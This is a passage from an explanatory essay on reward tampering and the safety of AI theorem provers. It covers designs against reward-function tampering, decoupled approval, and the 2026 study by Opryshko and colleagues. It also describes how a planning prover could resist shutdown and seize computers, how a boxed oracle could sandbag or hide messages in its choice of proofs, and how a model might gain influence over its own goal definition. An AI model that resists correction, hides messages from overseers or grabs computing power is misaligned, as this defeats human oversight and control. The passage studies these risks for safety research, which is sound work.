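- A TI-ignoring one has no instrumental goal to influence it (Claim 9). This also requires that its plans treat later predictive models as revealing nothing about the world.

Claim 8 could be a nuisance in practice, because an agent that preserves its predictive model may resist further training that would make its predictions more accurate.

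The harder problem is to write a reward function that reads the beliefs correctly. Suppose the world has two possible states. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence in the first state as (0.9, 0.1), while another might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second. Even with a fixed model, if the reward function misread some belief states, the agent could game it by getting into one of them. In a large neural network, nobody writes down in advance which pattern of activity means "this proof is valid".

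The belief state also has to include whether the agent has done the task. If the agent's observations never reveal this, training a model to predict them does not reward the model for representing it. This is less of a problem for a prover, because it can check a proof itself.

A reward function could also use the complete history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that rewards the agent only while it follows that policy, which rules out input tampering (Claim 7). But anyone who could write such a function could usually program the policy directly. A more practical version might inspect the prover's commands and give no reward if any touched the checker's files. This wouldn't help once the prover had replaced the reward function itself, so it would have to be combined with something like current-RF optimization.

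### Targets that the agent cannot influence

All of these designs except history-based rewards keep using the present version of either a reward function or a predictive model. Designers can also have the agent optimize a fixed quantity that it can learn about but not influence. Such a quantity is harder to specify and usually takes more computation to optimize, but the agent can plan for corrections without resisting them.

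One approach of this kind is direct learning, in which the agent tries to optimize the intended reward function and treats the user's data as evidence about it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed an early form in which even the reward signal is only evidence about an unknown true utility function.

Dewey's 2011 "value learners" also belong here. They keep a pool of possible utility functions and revise the probability of each as they learn. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on his proposal, uses the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich. To behave sensibly, the drone has to judge each action by the utility function it will have afterward, which looks like the mistake that current-RF optimization was meant to correct. According to the post, though, the drone can't make a utility function more probable by editing a file,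 because a fixed rule, rather than a physical process it could tamper with, determines which experiences count as evidence for which function.

Another approach is to use the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed some harmless fixed policy. In the grid, that policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that knows how the user makes corrections can work out that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one (Claim 5, under the same three assumptions as Claim 2).

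For a prover, the hypothetical checker could be the one the developers would have installed by Friday if the prover had done nothing all week. If the prover thinks there is an 80% chance that they would have fixed a bug by then, a bogus proof that relies on the bug is worth only 0.2, less than the 0.3 from honest search. Blocking the actual fix wouldn't raise the bogus proof's value, because that value depends on what the developers would have done if the prover had done nothing.

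But the developers may discover the bug only because they notice the prover's bogus proof. If the prover had done nothing, they wouldn't have repaired the kernel, so the prover would keep using the faulty version as its standard. Everitt and colleagues mention the general drawback that the agent may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it in the hypothetical case. They suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process as a whole, so that people can switch to a simpler rule if the process goes wrong.

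*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests decoupled approval, which changes how the agent collects feedback. Normally a supervisor gives feedback on the action the agent has just taken. With decoupled approval, the agent takes one action but gets feedback on another, which it samples separately.

A small calculation shows why this might help. Suppose a prover is equally likely to search honestly or to tamper. An unaltered supervisor gives honest search 0.3 and tampering 0, but a supervisor that the prover has tampered with gives everything 1. With ordinary feedback, tampering always receives 1 and honest search 0.3, so training favours tampering. With decoupled feedback, the supervisor is corrupted half the time, whichever action it is rating:

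| Action rated | Ordinary feedback | Decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Honest search | 0.3 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 |
| Tampering | 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |

A corrupted supervisor now gives both actions a rating of 1, so only the honest ratings differ, and training favours honest search. The method would fail if tampering made the supervisor approve only of tampering. Tampering would then still average 0.5, but honest search would average only 0.15.

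Uesato and colleagues compared their agents with others that received approval for the action they had just taken. Both kinds ignore long-term consequences, so the comparison tests whether decoupling matters or short-sightedness is enough. Another comparison agent lost reward whenever a neural network, trained on labelled examples, classified its behaviour as tampering.

### A test of current-RF optimization in 2026

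A prover trained on Lean's verdicts doesn't normally plan by scoring possible futures with an explicit reward function, so designers can't make it judge those futures by its present reward function just by changing a subscript in its objective. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the idea by restricting which experiences an agent may learn from.

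The agent first learns to estimate rewards and long-term value from a set of experiences that contain no tampering or gaming. Each later experience consists of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. When the reward differs noticeably from the agent's estimate, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. The present estimator then scores the behaviour of both copies, and the method discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower.

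In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary agent learned to use the switch. An agent trained with the new method continued to deliver diamonds and performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. The method did similarly well in all seven environments they tested, including three simulated robots.

If the estimator's score for each copy is always within ε of the true value, the method will reject any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε. But nothing guarantees that ε is small.

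Some of the success came from the clean early data, not the comparison of copies. When Opryshko and colleagues dropped the comparison and kept only a frozen reward model learned from that data, the agent still matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments. The comparison helped where the frozen model had errors. In the environment where they varied the amount of early training, the full method did no better than an ordinary agent when there was none.

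In the grid of Everitt and colleagues, the first reward function was wrong and the agent needed a correction. In the version by Opryshko and colleagues, the early data already favour diamonds, so the results show that an agent can preserve a good standard, not that it would accept a correction to a bad one. The method rejects experiences that would lead the agent away from its present standard, which makes it behave more like a TI-considering agent than a TI-ignoring one. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated start could entrench bad preferences.

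They also tested the method in the tomato-watering environment, where it prevented the agent from using the delusion box only when they supplied a model of the world that tracked the real tomatoes. This fits the analysis of input tampering, where scoring with the present reward function isn't enough if the function scores false observations. The method made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower, so it might also add a lot of training time for a prover that learned from Lean's verdicts.

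### Specifying a good reward function

Such methods do not correct flaws already present in the reward function. In a boat-racing game, an agent trained on the score learned to collect boosts over and over instead of following the track. Opryshko and colleagues point out that if their estimator had already learned to value the boosts, it would accept experiences that led to this behaviour. The agent can do this without tampering with the reward function, just as a prover can rely on an existing bug in its kernel without changing the kernel.

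Everitt and colleagues likewise say that their designs prevent tampering from being an instrumental goal but do not settle how to specify a good reward function. They also set aside harmful side effects and the possibility that a trained system optimizes something other than the function its designers chose.

Some researchers try to repair a flawed reward function instead of writing a perfect one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the original function and learns a correction to it from preferences between pairs of behaviours. Its environments include pandemic and traffic simulations. If the correction works, a current-RF agent has a better function to plan with, but a TI-considering agent, which takes into account how a changed reward function would alter its later behaviour, might resist the correction.

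The designers of a prover can solve much of this problem once they have settled on a formal statement. If the checker in Θₖ is sound, a bogus proof can't score well by the present function. A verified kernel such as con-leche comes close to providing that soundness. Nobody has a comparable proof that a function for scoring a robot's housework gives high scores only to clean houses.

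## Risks that remain when the target is purely formal

A prover that judges its plans with a sound kernel gains nothing by submitting a bogus proof or by rewriting the kernel. One could go further and argue that a system with the validity target has no reason to interfere with anything:

1. Whether a string is a proof of T does not depend on the state of the world.
2. So no change to the world can turn a string that isn't a proof of T into one that is.
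3. The system aims only to output a proof of T.
4. So the system has no reason to change the world.

Line 4 doesn't follow from the first three, though lines 1 and 2 are true and line 3 just describes the system. Lines 1 and 2 are about strings, and whether a string is a proof doesn't depend on anyone writing it down. Outputting a string, however, is an event. Nobody can change the prime factors of a 1,000-digit number, but someone who needs to know them will find them sooner with more computers. Finding a proof likewise takes time, computing power and a machine that keeps running, all of which depend on the world.

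Suppose that each day of search on one machine has a 1% chance of finding a proof of T, whatever happened on earlier days.

| Plan | Chance of outputting a valid proof |
|---|---|
| Search on one machine until the operators stop it after 10 days | 9.6% |
| Search on one machine for 30 days | 26% |
| Search on ten machines for 30 days | 95% |

A system that compares these plans by their chance of producing a valid proof has a reason to prevent an early shutdown and to take over nine more machines. A causal diagram would show a path from its actions through its computers to the submitted string that bypasses the checker. Lines 1 and 2 support only the conclusion that the system has no reason to change the world in order to make a string valid. It therefore has no incentive to fake a verdict, but it still has a reason to acquire whatever helps the search.

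Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, by default, have reasons to acquire computing power and other resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and try to formalize them mathematically. The worry is that even a goal as harmless as finding a valid proof can have harmful side effects when a powerful system pursues it.

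### The Riemann hypothesis thought experiment

In the best-known example, an AI is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, finds that the available computers aren't enough, and takes over the Earth's resources to build more. People often credit the example to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, though the Alignment Forum's entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that it possibly originates with him. Nick Bostrom gives a larger version in *Superintelligence* (2014), which John Danaher summarizes for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In that version, the AI turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as well as possible.

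An AI optimizing for a purely formal target, such as a valid proof, may produce the proof without ever tampering with the checker and still leave no humans alive.

An open problem suits the story better than most tasks because nobody knows in advance how much computing a proof will need, or whether any amount will be enough.

*Superintelligence 12*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that scenarios of this kind project an alpha-male psychology onto intelligence. Being smart, he says, is not the same as wanting something. But the thought experiment doesn't need an ambitious AI. The system takes computers because they make a proof more likely, which is also why it uses a lemma from a library. Pinker's point is a stronger objection to the assumption that every capable prover must plan like this, since some designs don't make plans about the world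 at all.

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and no catastrophe followed. That doesn't test the argument, which concerns a system that has the proof as its only aim, lacks the computers it needs and is able to seize them. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the search himself. He started in a simpler mathematical setting and moved to another that seemed to offer a chance of combining two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that he considers crucial. A person was choosing the direction, and the computers at hand were enough.

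### Enumerating, choosing and planning

Whether line 4 holds depends on how the prover works. The simplest prover goes through all possible strings, shortest first, and runs a checker on each until one passes. If a proof exists, this enumerating prover will eventually find it, but the search would usually take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

Leonid Levin's universal search is a cleverer version that runs every possible program in parallel and tests their outputs, instead of trying strings directly. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains it before presenting Hutter's own algorithm. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the running time, so short programs get the most. A simple variant gives the first program every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. For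 theorem proving, the test would be a kernel's check against T.

If some program of length l finds a proof, and the search needs time t to run it and check the result, Levin's search takes at most

$$2^{l} \cdot t$$

This is within a constant factor of the best program's time, even if no one knows which program is best. But the factor is usually enormous. If the best program is 100 bits long and needs one second, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or about 4 × 10²² years.

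Hutter's algorithm removes most of that factor. It starts with a slow program p* that solves the problem, or just a formal specification of the solution, and divides its time among three processes. One, with 10% of the time, lists all formal proofs and looks for any showing that some other program p always gives the same answers as p* within a time bound tₚ. Another, also with 10%, calculates these bounds for the input x. The third gets the remaining 80% and runs the program with the lowest bound so far. The total time is at most

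$$5 \cdot t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where the middle term covers the work of calculating the bound. For hard enough inputs, the algorithm is therefore only about five times slower than the best program whose correctness and speed it can prove. The catch is cₚ, which doubles with every extra bit in the length of that proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's formula makes it more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. He admits that the constants are tremendous.

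Neither algorithm compares courses of action. When an enumerating prover runs out of memory, it stops, because it has no instructions for getting more. Strictly speaking, it has no aims, so line 3 describes it only loosely, but line 4 is true.

Levin's search runs every program, including programs that plan. On an abstract machine, such a program could only output a string for testing, but on a real computer it might exploit a bug in the software that runs it. It would probably be long, though, and Levin's search gives a 10,000-bit program only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the running time. Hutter's algorithm, by contrast, runs a program only after proving that it gives the right answers.

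A more practical prover estimates how likely strings are to be proofs of T and outputs the most likely one, with no plan beyond that output. This resembles what Holden Karnofsky called a tool in a 2012 passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 16*, another discussion of Bostrom's book. A tool calculates which action would score highest on some measure and displays the result, while an agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but has no goal that would lead it to trick the driver into taking it.

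This one-output prover works with the time and computers it is given. It can't improve its score by asking the operators for more, because a request for another week isn't a proof of T, and a valid proof with that request in a comment scores no higher than the proof alone.

Participants in *Superintelligence 16* read Bostrom as thinking that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, so tools will share the problems of agents. For provers, the risk depends largely on what they search over. AlphaProof plans many steps ahead, but its steps are tactics, and the outcomes it considers are states of a Lean proof. If a prover can also run commands on a real computer, its search may turn up "copy this program to another server" as a good next step.

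A planning prover chooses commands as well as strings, and it scores both by how likely they are to lead to a valid proof.

| Prover | Validity doesn't depend on the world (lines 1 and 2) | It aims to output a proof (line 3) | It has no reason to change the world (line 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerating | true | only loosely | true |
| One-output | true | true, but it compares only strings | true, if its search can't issue commands |
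| Planning | true | true | false |

Developers still have some reason to build planning provers. An agent that can write and run its own programs can test a conjecture on a million examples before trying to prove it. *Superintelligence 16* describes a more general pressure to build agents instead of tools, which are slower because they keep people involved in every decision.

### Limits on time and computing

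Giving the prover one machine and counting only proofs that arrive within an hour would remove the reason to build a data centre, but the prover might still break into existing computers, which may take only minutes. *Superintelligence 12* lists short time horizons, along with goals that take few resources to fulfil, among the features that make investment in infrastructure less worthwhile.

The effect of a time limit also depends on whether it is part of the target. If the operators simply cut the power after an hour, a planning prover can gain by stopping them, just as it gained by avoiding the shutdown after ten days. If the limit is part of the target, a proof that arrives after 61 minutes earns no credit, so the prover gains nothing from the extra minute. But a target that refers to an hour and a particular machine is no longer purely formal. Counting the program's own steps looks more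 mathematical, but a planner could start a second program elsewhere, whose steps wouldn't count.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 16* suggested limiting energy instead, by asking for a solution within a set number of megajoules and having the system halt once it had used them. Another commenter pointed out that the system might solve the easy problems, falsely claim that the hard ones needed more energy, and use any surplus for something else. The proposed defence was for auditors to request parts of a record of the system's computation, without the system knowing beforehand which parts they would choose. It remained an open question whether that would work for complex tasks.

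Designers could also tell the system to stop once it is successful enough, but according to Danaher's summary, Bostrom doubts that this helps. An AI with the goal of making a million paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so it always has some reason to make more or to build a bigger computer to check again. A prover could similarly assign some probability to a memory fault having spoiled its last check. Designers could instead let the system stop at 95% confidence, but Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees it will reach 95% by a route people would consider sensible.

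Danaher doesn't know what to make of possibilities this remote. The worry about leftover doubt seems to be the weaker part of Bostrom's argument, because even a tiny penalty for using computers would outweigh a one-in-a-billion improvement in confidence. But the validity target contains no penalties, so somebody has to add them, and a small one wouldn't deter a prover that hasn't found a proof yet.

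A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed a more sweeping condition: tell the AI to make ten paperclips without disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. He thought anyone who could specify the paperclips could also specify the rest. With proofs, the target is much easier to specify than the condition, because the rules of proof fit into a small kernel, while nobody has a definition of "going on as usual" that a program could check.

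### Yudkowsky's provability oracle

Designers can also restrict what the system can do without changing its aims. In discussions of superintelligence, "oracle" often means an AI that only answers questions, although Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, note that it can also mean a module that other software consults on one subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a dialogue about how far one would have to restrict an oracle to make it safe. It ends with what he calls the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory.

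If an AI is built only to answer questions, somebody still has to specify that goal correctly. This restriction would also make the AI less useful, and if the AI answered by writing the code for another AI that acts in the world, people would be no safer than without it.

Alice then puts the machine in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link to send its answers. Bob worries about the radio waves its circuits give off. She runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware, but he says it can still manipulate whoever reads the answers. She decides not to tell it about people, and he says it might deduce a lot about them from its own code.

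She limits the answers to a few bits and releases them at set times so that a delay can't carry a message. She would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world safely through the development of AI. Bob objects that if the builders got the AI's goals wrong, any answer could be steering them towards a hostile AI.

In Alice's last version, people choose the theorems in advance. The AI sends formal proofs from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms to a verifier. The verifier outputs 0 or 1, and then thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work.

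Unlike the earlier versions, this version doesn't require anyone to trust the answer. If the verifier is sound, an output of 1 means that T has a proof, whatever the AI was trying to achieve. The thermite destroys the proof and any changes it may have made to the verifier's memory.

The AI can still fail on purpose. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, an essay that develops the same arrangement, treats this as a potentially fatal obstacle. If people submit 100 theorems that the AI could prove, it can produce any of 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of success and failure, and the pattern may influence what they ask or build next. They could commit beforehand to which questions they will ask after which answers, but then they would need to know in advance how to reach their goal. To stop the AI from using delays as signals, they could wait a set time before releasing any answer and count late answers as failures.

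The verifier must also be sound, because a kernel with a bug like the one behind the Collatz disproof could output a 1 for a false theorem.

Yudkowsky's oracle is a way to use a system whose aims nobody trusts, so it doesn't depend on the system aiming for a valid proof. The sealed chamber would still be necessary if the system did have that aim. A prover that plans and aims only for a valid proof would have no reason to withhold one, but it could have a reason to get out of the chamber and find more computers.

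### What one bit is worth

Bob grants that the box might be safe but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and he asks how that would save the world. She says the box could advance mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. He replies that MIRI researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. He says the box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but would put his own ahead by perhaps a month.

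The Riemann proof is a fair test of how useful a bare "yes" is, because for some time people had little more than that. They knew that the hypothesis was true but not why. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

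Even so, the "yes" was valuable, because mathematicians had spent decades proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is always correct if a generalized version of the hypothesis holds. Knowing only that such a hypothesis is true is enough to remove the condition from every result that depends on it.

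But the oracle would have destroyed the file that Rubinstein and others are using to work out why the hypothesis is true. It would also have prevented Alpöge and Claude from finding the proof as they did, by exchanging ideas throughout.

Theorems about software are probably the best case for the oracle, because people often want only the verdict. Someone relying on con-leche needs to know that its soundness theorem is true, not how the proof goes. But a person had to decide what to prove, as Bob would expect, and Claude wrote both the proof and the program, which an oracle limited to one bit couldn't have delivered.

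*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a way around that limit. A commenter objected that a 1 shows only that a problem has a solution, and the reply was that a series of yes-or-no questions can extract the solution itself. To get a program that meets a formal specification, people first find the length of the shortest one by asking whether any is shorter than 1,000 bits, then 500, and so on. Then they ask whether one of that length begins with 0, and determine the remaining bits one at a time. Once the length is known, an 800-bit program takes about 800 more questions.

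The answer is always the shortest program that meets the specification, with ties broken alphabetically, so the AI cannot choose which one people get. But when the answer is "no", the AI must also prove that none of an astronomical number of candidates meets the specification. The essay proposes interactive proofs for this, in which the verifier asks the prover a series of partly random questions. Such a proof can be short even when a written one would be enormous, but nobody knows how much extra computing the prover would need.

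The evidence from 2026 suggests that Bob underestimated how much a proved theorem can be worth to mathematicians and programmers. His narrower claim, that a box like this wouldn't do much to protect the world from other AIs, has held up better. A more reliable proof checker helps with one part of that problem, but it is hard to think of a theorem that would help with most of it.

Using the box could make matters worse. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* warns that public knowledge of what the box can do would probably attract more investment in AI. A single output of 1 would reveal this ability if the theorem was famous. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI.

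### Readable proofs and theorems that the system chooses

Most of the mathematical insight is in the proofs, but relaxing the rules so that people can read them would let the system pass information to those readers. Any provable theorem has many proofs, and the system chooses which of them people see. It can name a variable x or y and prove two lemmas in either order, and the kernel would accept every version. If each of the 17 million lines in the Riemann proof allowed just one such choice between two options, the choices could carry 17 million bits, or about two megabytes, enough for several hundred thousand words of English.

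A one-output prover with the validity target has no reason to put a message in its output. A planning prover that expects to work on more theorems might have a reason, if the message could persuade readers to give it more computers. A system with some other aim could use the same space for instructions to a future AI or for code that exploits the reader's software.

Exporting the proof as plain data removes executable code, and a program could rename all the variables and put the lemmas in a standard order. These steps would eliminate the easiest places to hide something, but the system could still choose which argument to use, and the argument is what people want to read. Requiring the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs would leave the system no choice, but proving that no shorter proof exists could be much harder than proving the theorem.

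Alice finally suggests that the AI could propose theorems itself, perhaps to show researchers the outline of a theory of AI. This would address Bob's complaint that thinking up theorems is most of the work, but it is also the suggestion that worries him most. An AI that can prove 1,000 theorems and shows people ten of them can choose from about 2.6 × 10²³ selections, all containing only true theorems. It could present a design for a new AI with a proof, correctly accepted by the verifier, that the design has some attractive property, and leave out a flaw that the property doesn't cover.

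## Whether goals about the world can be stated formally

A verifier can confirm a property of a design, but people usually want to know how the finished thing will behave. Most of the jobs they want AI to do are also about the world, such as curing a patient or keeping a house clean. A prover whose target is validity gains nothing by faking a verdict. Could a medical AI have a target with the same advantage?

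A prover that doubts a checker's verdict can recheck the proof, because a proof is a string that a program can read. But whether a patient is cured depends on the cells in the patient's body, which a program can't take as input, so any judge has to rely on scans, blood tests and what the patient reports. An AI that aims for a clear scan could get one by scanning a healthy person instead. That would not help an AI that aims for the cure, but its designers would have to find a way to state that goal formally.

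In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines a superintelligent system tasked with finding a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body. He warns that it will act as programmed, and that the program may not match its makers' intentions well. For example, cremating the body would eliminate the cells. A formal version of the task would also have to define "cell", "cancerous" and "body" in whatever terms the AI uses to describe the world.

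### A verified program in a real pump

Verified software falls between a purely formal goal, such as finding a proof, and a goal about the world, such as keeping a patient healthy. For example, programmers could prove that an insulin pump's software never orders more than five units in an hour, whatever readings it receives.

| Claim | What its truth depends on |
|---|---|
| The string s proves that the program respects the limit | The string, the program's text and the rules of proof |
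| The program never orders more than five units in an hour | The program's text |
| The pump never delivers more than five units in an hour | The chip, the motor and the tubing as well |
| The patient's blood sugar stays in a healthy range | All of that, plus the sensor, the patient's body and lunch |

An AI could have the formal target of writing a program and a valid proof that the program stays within the limit. Tampering with a pump wouldn't help it meet that target, but neither would making sure that any pump worked.

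The programmers could prove a more ambitious theorem by adding a model of the body. They might prove that if blood sugar follows certain equations, and the sensor is never off by more than 10%, then blood sugar stays between 4 and 10 millimoles per litre. "Blood sugar" here is a variable in the equations, so the theorem applies to a patient only if the patient's body follows them. Whether it does is an empirical question. Fetzer made a similar point about programs and the machines that run them. If the AI may choose the equations, it could choose ones that make the proof easy.

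### Christiano's definition of a goal

Another approach is to leave the description of a good outcome to somebody's judgment, and to define that judgment mathematically. *Indirect normativity*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the general idea as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The name comes from Bostrom. *Indirect decision theory* puts it as a utility function over possible worlds w:

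$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be, after an idealized process of reflection}$$

The AI should then choose the action that makes the expected value of U as high as possible.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to turn the right-hand side into mathematics. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, didn't consider the result an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He did think it was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without any caveats and not obviously cause a disaster. His summary for the forum LessWrong, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, and the discussion below it explain how the definition works:

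1. Researchers record detailed data about one person's brain.
2. They define H as the simplest mathematical model that fits the data.
3. They define an ideal computer with unlimited time and memory. A Turing machine would do, or a version of the programming language Python that never runs out of memory.
4. The definition lets H type programs into this computer and read the results for as long as H likes.
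5. Whatever H finally outputs fixes U.

These steps are meant to specify U without anyone having to build or run anything, just as "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi" specifies a particular digit even if nobody ever calculates it. Christiano expected H to start by creating a very pleasant place to work and some company, perhaps copies of itself or people from simulated worlds like Earth. They could then take as long as they needed to decide what should be done.

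An AI with this goal could not change U by threatening the person whose brain the researchers had scanned, just as rewriting Lean does not change C. A living judge might give in and approve of everything, but H depends on a fixed string of data from before the threat. The AI's actions can change only the world that U scores. The AI would still need sensors to find out what that world is like, but it would treat their readings as evidence, like the agent that learns about a hidden reward function.

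### QACI

Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), uses a trace that a person leaves in the world, rather than a brain scan. Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, written for the research organization Orthogonal.

Suppose a researcher's computer shows her a file with a question on Monday morning. She works on the question all day and saves her answer in another file. We can then ask what she would have saved if the first file had contained a different question, such as what utility function an AI should maximize. The AI's goal is to follow the answer she would have given. If Monday is over before anyone turns on the AI, nothing it does can affect that answer. One day is short for such a question, but her answer could be a new question for another hypothetical day, and so on.

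A mathematical description of a whole world doesn't label anything as "her computer", so the definition has to find the files by their contents. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* does this with a function that splits a world into a piece of data and everything else. It also supplies ways to put different data in the same place and to extract data from other worlds "in the same way". Most of the time this would return garbage, but the hope is that it works often enough for the right answers to stand out from the noise.

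*Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* concludes that the goal of making as many diamonds as possible would be harder to formalize than QACI. It would require a definition of diamonds that still holds whatever the AI discovers about physics. QACI points to a file instead, which is easier. The drawback is that the person in the interval gets all the power, so if she wanted diamonds, the AI would make diamonds.

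### Whether the definition picks out the right judgment

Commenters on *Formalizing value extrapolation* had many worries about what H might do. Someone shut in a box for life to answer a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that H's unlimited computer could provide comfort and company. But H might then be tempted to put off the work forever to enjoy itself, or might change so much that its final judgment had little to do with what it valued at the start. Christiano himself pointed out that H would soon realize that it was hypothetical, and might then change its mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If human values are largely selfish, H might decide that the AI should serve H and its simulated friends instead of the people who built it.

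The definition might also never produce an answer, because H could run a program that never stops. One could prevent this by cutting off any program that would take more than, say, a million years, but Christiano eventually wanted H to be able to run computations of any length.

These are versions of a mistranslated theorem, and they are harder to find, because a reader can learn from the definition of U what process produces the judgment but not what the judgment will be. They could also do much more harm than proving the wrong theorem.

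### Guessing a quantity that nobody can compute

No real AI could calculate U by running the process that defines it. Christiano answered that an AI could instead reason about what the process would probably output, as people can. We don't need to simulate H to be fairly confident that H would disapprove of torture. An AI that could follow any reasoning we can follow would reach the same conclusion.

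Being unsure about U could even make the AI careful. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that U assigns a plan +10 and a 10% chance that U assigns it −1,000. The plan's expected value is 9 − 100 = −91, so the AI should not carry it out.

One commenter objected to the assumption that the AI can follow our reasoning. Suppose the researchers give the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code that is easy to calculate from the data but infeasible to reverse. The definition of H then begins with a brute-force search for the data that match the code. If the code is long enough to prevent accidental matches, this definition gives exactly the same U. People who know where the data came from can still tell that U penalizes torture, but the AI can't work this out from the definition alone.

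Christiano replied that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The commenter wondered what it would ask, since people can't define "torture" formally either. Christiano seems to be right on this point, at least for today's models, which understand the word well. But the AI would also have to work out that the person behind the code is someone like the people around it. That depends on knowledge of where its definition came from, which the definition doesn't include.

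Like a planning prover, an AI that wants to know more about U may have a reason to take over more computers, and it might start long before it understood well what H would want. One participant in the discussion thought that an AI smart enough to see why taking over the world would be useful would probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. Another worried that the AI might never get past the destructive stage. The safer outcome requires the AI to learn that H cares about people before it learns how to get rid of them.

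### Influence on a fixed definition

In one of his replies, Christiano said the process would probably output only a number, which the AI would try to make as high as possible. Even if the number is fixed, it could depend on how the AI makes decisions, because H could use its unlimited computer to simulate the AI and give a high number if the AI behaves well. No event in the AI's world would cause the number to change.

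If the AI can affect the number in this way, it might also affect H's choice of standard by behaving so that H, while studying it, settles on one that is easy to maximize. One commenter suggested treating this as "a kind of reverse AI box problem", in which H keeps the AI out of its own simulation until H knows how to study the AI safely. The validity target doesn't have this weakness, because the rules of proof don't include anyone who might think about the prover.

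Other parties might also influence the definition. Step 2 defines H as the simplest model that fits the brain data, and a standard measure of simplicity is the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. Roughly, it gives a program of l bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ and predicts new data by combining the programs that reproduce the data so far. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano argued that intelligent beings inside some of these programs might manipulate the predictions.

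A short program can describe simple laws of physics and run them for a very long time. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that life may develop in some of the resulting universes and gradually gain control of more and more of its universe. The program also needs an output channel, a rule for reading data from its universe. In the Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off by a few fixed rules, the program could read a particular cell at regular intervals.

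A civilization in such a universe might work out that its physics is a short program and that someone elsewhere may be using such programs to make predictions. It could then try to control the output channel. For a long time it would output exactly the data the other party observed, so that its program kept its weight. Then, when an important decision depended on the next prediction, it would output whatever served its own aims.

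The honest program needs enough bits to describe our physics and to locate one particular brain scan on one particular planet. Suppose, for illustration, that this takes 1,000 bits, and that a program containing the manipulators takes 960. The manipulators' program then gets 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times the weight, so step 2 would select it as H. It would match the person's brain data perfectly and then output a U that its inhabitants had chosen.

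In an exchange about *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano retold the argument as a story about our descendants. They discover that physics is a tiny Turing machine, perhaps with 22 states, and devote a small fraction of their resources to influencing whoever may be running it. They can't tell how the machine produces its output, so they try many channels at once, without ever finding out whether any of them works. These include extremely high-energy experiments, patterns of star-sized clumps of matter and vast numbers of cameras.

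His critic thought this ignorance was fatal. A modest machine with 80 output instructions, with three possibilities each, has 3⁸⁰ (about 10³⁸) possible output rules, and nothing the inhabitants observe favours one over another. Christiano answered that they only have to influence a larger share of the rules than the share that happens to read off one ordinary camera on Earth. He thought this would be easy and wouldn't require finding the right rule.

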